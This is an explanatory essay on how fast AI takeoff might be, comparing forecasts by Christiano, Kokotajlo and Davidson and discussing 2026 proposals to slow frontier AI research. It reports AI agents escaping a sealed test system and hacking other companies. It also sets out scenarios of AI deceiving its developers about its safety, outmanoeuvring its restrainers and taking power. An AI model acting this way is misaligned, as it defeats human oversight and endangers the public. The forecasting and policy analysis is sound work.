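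Christiano argued that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. At that point its abilities might double in a year, then in six months, then in three. He saw no reason to expect AI to overtake researchers only once its abilities could double in ten seconds. If some system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier one could have gone through it in a month, and would have done so first.

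This reply is good as long as developers use each system as soon as it helps. Christiano granted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. Anthropic, at least, has not waited. Christiano said that AI would at some stage make people and machines together twice as productive at AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests that the company is near that stage. But reaching it gradually is little evidence of how long the next stage will last.

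Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed coding assistants, soon after OpenAI released an early one, Codex. Christiano guessed that its value might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. Claude Code, a later product from Anthropic, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Christiano's rough figures were far too low, but he was right that such tools would be valuable well before any explosion.

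Christiano and Yudkowsky never found a good bet on takeoff speed. Christiano suggested betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any disaster. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a recession, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. But as Christiano noted, Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended.

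### Is there still time for a four-year doubling?

If superintelligence comes within a few years, it may already be too late for world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Suppose output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and the first one-year doubling begins in January 2029. For takeoff to count as slow, output would have to grow by about 37% in 2027 and again in 2028. Current economic statistics show no sign that growth will speed up that much.

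Christiano's expectations seem to have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. He reportedly wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. On that schedule, the world economy would not have time to complete a four-year doubling before takeoff. Christiano had always considered a fast takeoff possible, though he thought a slow one more likely.

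A fast takeoff would mean that weaker AI had sped up AI research much more than it had sped up everything else.

### Kokotajlo's case against world output

World output could also be the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, matters most. He thinks this could easily come years before growth accelerates.

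He argues that the two events have different requirements. To speed up the world economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than human workers, and firms have to design products, build factories and win customers from established rivals. But a single very clever AI might be able to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad goals might need to do even less. If its developers' safety method had failed, it would only have to persuade powerful people that the method had worked, and many of them would already believe that.

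Kokotajlo also describes how output could fail to grow even if AI were good enough to transform the economy, because countries in a new cold war kept their best AI to themselves instead of selling it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Someone relying on growth figures would have noticed the change long after it was too late for most of the conquered peoples to resist. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, which is loose because the conquests took generations and involved no machine pursuing its own goals. Still, the conquests show that control can pass from one group to another without much change in total output.

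Christiano's test could therefore be wrong in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable AI products have alarmed everyone, many developers have comparable systems, and small failures have given plenty of warning. But the products take years to affect output, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, although society had years of notice.

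In his other scenario, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI soon outmanoeuvres the people who want to restrain it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff under the test, although the decisive moment comes with little warning.

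Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower, in his sense, if small failures come before catastrophic ones, the leading AIs differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. He accepts that these conditions are harder to measure than output but thinks they are closer to what people care about.

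In a later comment, Kokotajlo says that he discussed the essay with Christiano and neither changed his mind. Christiano objected to the historical example and argued that AI products would take far less time to develop than past products, so firms could use each generation of AI in the months or years before a much better one appeared. The argument about development time is plausible for software, which customers can start using the same day, but much weaker for medicines or robots.

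The *Takeoff speeds report* partly agrees with Kokotajlo. Davidson uses output because it tends to go with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation, but he admits that economic signs may appear only long after AI has gained dangerous abilities. World output therefore gives poor warning of those abilities. It is a better measure of transfer, because it stays flat while the gains remain inside an AI company and rises when they reach ordinary firms.

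### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson avoided some of these problems by measuring what AI could do instead of its effect on output. His takeoff begins when AI can readily do 20% of the intellectual tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can readily do 100%. "Readily" means that firms could profitably put the AI to work with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, whether or not they have done so.

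The model tracks effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson guessed that training the 100% system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system. He expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take nearly six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate.

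Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), gave these chances for the length of takeoff, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Chance |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% |
| Under 1 year | about 25% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% |

He stressed that these figures were not robust and that new arguments could easily change them. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so a three-year takeoff would have lasted roughly seven and a half years without it.

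Astral Codex Ten repeats a rough calculation for why the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of one person's work. Suppose ideas become so much harder to find that a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million years, by the time AI reaches human level. A developer with enough computing power to train such an AI might be able to run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of that power. They would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the copies never get in each other's way or wait for experiments.

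Davidson distinguished takeoff in AI's abilities from takeoff in its effects, which is close to the difference between the machine's speed and society's. If AI did what people wanted, he expected its effects to lag behind its abilities. He thought firms and governments would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%, because organisations adopt technology slowly, workers resist being replaced, and people would be wary of handing over important decisions. Superintelligence would then arrive well before the economy had fully adopted earlier systems.

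If AIs had goals of their own, their effects might instead grow faster than their abilities. Rules and caution would limit those effects only until the AIs tried to take power.

The model's timeline is now badly out of date. It put human-level AI in about 2043 and investors' recognition of AI's importance in about 2034, a date that already looked far too late to Astral Codex Ten in 2023. In the model, earlier human-level AI should also mean a faster takeoff. When Davidson cut the computing power needed for human-level AI by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25% to 40%, and the chance of one in under three years rose from 50% to 70%.

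His later work also shifts the emphasis. In his 2023 model, takeoffs of under a year depended heavily on developers quickly buying a larger share of the world's chips. By 2025, he and his co-authors thought there was about an even chance that software progress could accelerate without extra chips, which makes it more plausible that AI could speed up alone. His 2026 model adds up the feedback between sectors, giving the wider economy a larger role in the explosion.

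### What each position predicts

Other forecasters now also track abilities more than output. One of their milestones is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the *AI 2027* team's median date for this milestone was July 2027.

That article also shows how much the date could depend on the outside world. It adapts the authors' model to distinguish two kinds of judgement. One is predicting whether an idea that works in a small experiment will also work at full scale, which an AI company can check for itself. The other is telling whether a better test score will make the system more useful in practice, which is hard to measure and may require real customers. If both kinds improve equally fast, the model reaches the milestone in June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, the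 date moves to February 2029. Those extra 20 months would give society more time even if nothing outside the company sped up.

The three positions therefore differ in what to watch for, as well as in how long takeoff lasts. If only the machine speeds up, people will get little warning from growth figures and will have to watch AI companies directly. If civilisation speeds up too, ordinary economic statistics should show it early. If the outside world limits the pace, the important question is whether it also limits AI research.

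| Position | Calendar speed | Speed relative to society | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machine speeds up | Fast, perhaps months | Fast, because society adapts at its old pace | AI research keeps accelerating while world output and physical technology stay near their old trends, and developers keep their best systems for themselves |
| Civilisation speeds up with it | Probably years, but shorter if the economy supplies many more chips | Slower, if institutions speed up by a larger factor than AI research does | World growth rises well above 5% a year, robots and factories improve quickly, and several developers stay close to the lead |
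| The outside world limits the pace | Slow if the limits also hold back AI research, fast if they don't | Slow in the first case, fast in the second | Untested ideas pile up and firms adopt AI slowly; AI research also levels off if it needs more chips or feedback from real use |

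## How the answer changes the expected effects on society

A one-year takeoff could leave a single company more powerful than any government, or it could make hundreds of firms and dozens of countries much richer. The outcome depends less on how long takeoff lasts than on who shares in the speed-up. Sharing also affects how much warning people get and how well they can protect themselves.

### When a lead becomes decisive

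In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world. He thought a fast takeoff made such a lead more likely, because the first project could finish its takeoff before any other had started. If takeoff lasted many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

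Even a long lead isn't always decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders would have had to start another war to do so. A superintelligence could be much more useful than a few bombs, because it could plan, persuade and hack as well as design weapons. But its owners would still have to want to take over, unless the AI sought control for its own goals.

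Davidson and colleagues studied the feedback loops in software, chip design and chip factories, and argue that power would go to whoever owns the resources required for an intelligence explosion.

| What the explosion needs | Who would control it | Countries most likely to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| Better software and chip technology | The same owners, though chip suppliers would have indirect influence | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
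| Better software, chip technology and many more factories | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy firms | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

An explosion in software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company, if it was large enough to put that country or company very far ahead. Davidson and colleagues add in a footnote that the company's leaders might then use AI to carry out a coup.

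Even if software progress can accelerate by itself, one company might not end up dominant. Software might improve a great deal and then stall, as in one of the same study's scenarios. The leader would then have to buy chips from suppliers who could refuse to sell, and its rivals would have time to catch up. Governments can also shut down data centres in their countries. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, even though the company was ahead of nearly all its rivals. A government might instead take over the leading project, which would concentrate power even more.

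A broad explosion might not keep power widely spread either. Suppose two countries start with equally large robot industries, and one doubles its industry every year and the other every 18 months. After six years the first has grown 64-fold and the second 16-fold, so the first is four times as large. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries might grow faster, because they can approve new factories quickly and perhaps make their people save more. Even if many states gain power together, their citizens may not, because a ruler whose machines do most of the work needs people's labour and taxes less, and so has less reason to listen to them.

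Believing that the winner will take everything is dangerous even if the belief is false. In 1998 Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the last few hours of the race, when both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. The states would have much less reason to gamble if they expected the runner-up to get most of the benefits a few months later.

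### Seeing it coming

When a speed-up stays inside one company, outsiders know mainly what the company tells them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Nobody could have learned of it by testing the models on sale. Similarly, when Anthropic argued earlier in the year that AI was already speeding up its research, it relied partly on previously unpublished internal data.

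Keeping a dangerous model private means fewer people can misuse it, but outsiders may also see less of what AI can do. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of its most capable new models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

The effects of a more widely shared technology are harder to hide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed some of its agents had got out of a sealed test system, connected to the internet and broken into the computers of at least two other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking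 computers. Such a failure is useful as a warning only while the agents are too weak to do much worse.

People might get the most warning from an intelligence explosion that needed new factories, because chip plants take years to build, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites. A company that only improves its software can work in the buildings it already has.

### Better defences and less time to decide

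Sharing a powerful AI gives more people a way to defend themselves. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. His company recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search.

A hospital with the same model could also find its own weak points. But its staff would have to install each fix without switching off the machines that patients depend on, while a criminal with a copy of the model could attack the same day. Defence against disease would be slower still, because factories have to make vaccines and nurses have to give them. So the bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI also delay many of the defences against it. Defenders would gain most from getting the model before attackers do,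 as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Governments would have the same trouble with their decisions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a law takes 18 months to pass and developers release a new generation of models every three months, the law arrives six generations late. If a faster economy helps developers release one every six weeks, the law arrives about 12 generations late. AI could draft the law in minutes and predict the effects of every clause, but legislators would still have to debate it and persuade their voters. They could save time by deciding in advance what a developer must prove before training a stronger model, rather than writing a new law for each new danger.

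### Riches without control

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Most people would benefit only if these gains spread. An economy growing at 3% a year is about a third larger after ten years, while one growing at 30% is almost 14 times as large. If the speed-up stayed inside one company, people would get only what its owners, or the AI, chose to sell or give away. That could still be a lot, as it is for two years in *AI 2027*. If outside bottlenecks limited the speed of progress, people would probably get better software and advice long before they got new medicines or cheaper houses.

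Even rapid growth could leave some people out, including some who live close to those who benefit. In the 1998 symposium, Vinge guessed that the country someone lived in would soon matter much less. He thought something like a "third world" might instead be scattered throughout the world, "perhaps even city block by city block", and expected this to cause acute social strains.

He didn't think old equipment would hold the poor blocks back. New technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had spent heavily on the old kind. He didn't say what would make neighboring blocks differ, but money and access are likely causes. One building might house an AI company whose staff work with unreleased models, while the clinic next door waits for permission to use last year's. People in the clinic would notice the difference, but national averages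 would hide most of it because every country would contain both kinds of block.

People might also get the technology without gaining the ability to build or understand it. A town could have free electricity, excellent medicine and more food than it needed, from systems that nobody there could repair or even describe. Its people would be rich by today's standards, but they would have little choice if the systems' owner changed the terms, and they couldn't tell whether the systems were still working in their interest. They could vote on how to run the systems, but they wouldn't understand the plans they were choosing between.

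Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, warn that even with good goals, an AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published on 30 November 2026, therefore proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would apply to the gap between people and machines rather than to the machines' speed. If better teaching or brain implants made people more capable, the limit would presumably let AI become more capable too. But nobody has a good common scale for human and AI capability, so a regulator would have trouble telling when a company had reached the limit.

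The same document says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That may be true, but competition also makes it hard for any one company to slow down.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI research

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was an attempt to deal with that pressure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

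The open letter quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* starts from the possibility that AI speeds up only its own progress. It says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because every company might be happier if they all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

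Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would bind all companies at or near the frontier, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the main points. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a model or using it internally, and would have to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release, and a company could not take its models past certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

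The outline also includes a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Training currently takes about three months, so each round of self-improvement would take at least five or six months. This might help because, as Ord showed, growth from self-improvement can't become infinite in a finite time if every round has a minimum length.

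The company would keep working while it waited, though, using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in the latest takeoff model from the *AI 2027* team. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would provide far less time than that.

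Their figures come from one model, but they give a sense of when the wait would matter. Adding 126 days would make a one-year takeoff about a third longer, but a ten-year takeoff only about 3% longer. If AI research needed new chips to continue, some of the wait might also overlap with the wait for those chips. So the speed limit is mainly a precaution against a fast explosion in software.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, but its safety and security staff can use the model immediately. That gives people working on defence a short head start, which could be worth more than the delay. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that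 14 days is much less than Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes this to pressure from competition and investors.

If American companies alone had to wait, China might catch up. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 126-day delay could erase between a third and two thirds of their lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, to protect the lead while companies slow down.

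### The case against the proposals

Some critics think the proposals are much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, and says the November essay amounts to about 85. He thinks developers need to stop completely. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

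David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the large companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which big companies can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and all the revenue of one earning $20 million.

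Amodei's outline would exempt most small companies, since it covers only those at or near the frontier. Sacks's argument is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, because it would have to start paying just as it became a threat to the leaders. The waiting period could instead help followers catch up, because in Anthropic's version it applies only to models that advance the frontier and so slows whoever is ahead. A law could therefore entrench the leaders through its audits while shrinking their lead through its waiting period, and which effect was larger would depend on the details.

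Many critics also distrust the people making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their employers. Giving governments the power to block training addresses Karpf's worry better, provided officials can judge the evidence without relying on the companies.

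Sacks would rather hold companies liable for the harm their products do than make them seek approval first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability could work well if AI spreads gradually and does many small kinds of harm, because courts would have cases to learn from and companies could afford the damages. It would do little about a sudden intelligence explosion inside one company, where there might be nobody to sue until it was too late. Sacks considers that danger exaggerated, and he told CBS News in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

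Delay would also cause deaths that are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people who would have lived. Amodei feels this personally, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 10 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about one in 800. Someone who puts that chance at 10% might easily believe that four more months of safety work would reduce it by that much, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 would have to reject the delay on these numbers.

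The supposition favors the case against delay, because few of those deaths could be prevented on the first day if treatments still needed trials and factories. How much a delay harms patients depends on the kind of bottleneck. If every new drug needs two years of testing, discovering the dementia pill four months later means patients get it four months later. But if hospitals can test only ten drugs a year and already have 40 good candidates waiting, they have four years of testing to do even if AI supplies no more. A four-month delay would then do patients very little harm, unless the next model would have found a drug worth testing before those already waiting.
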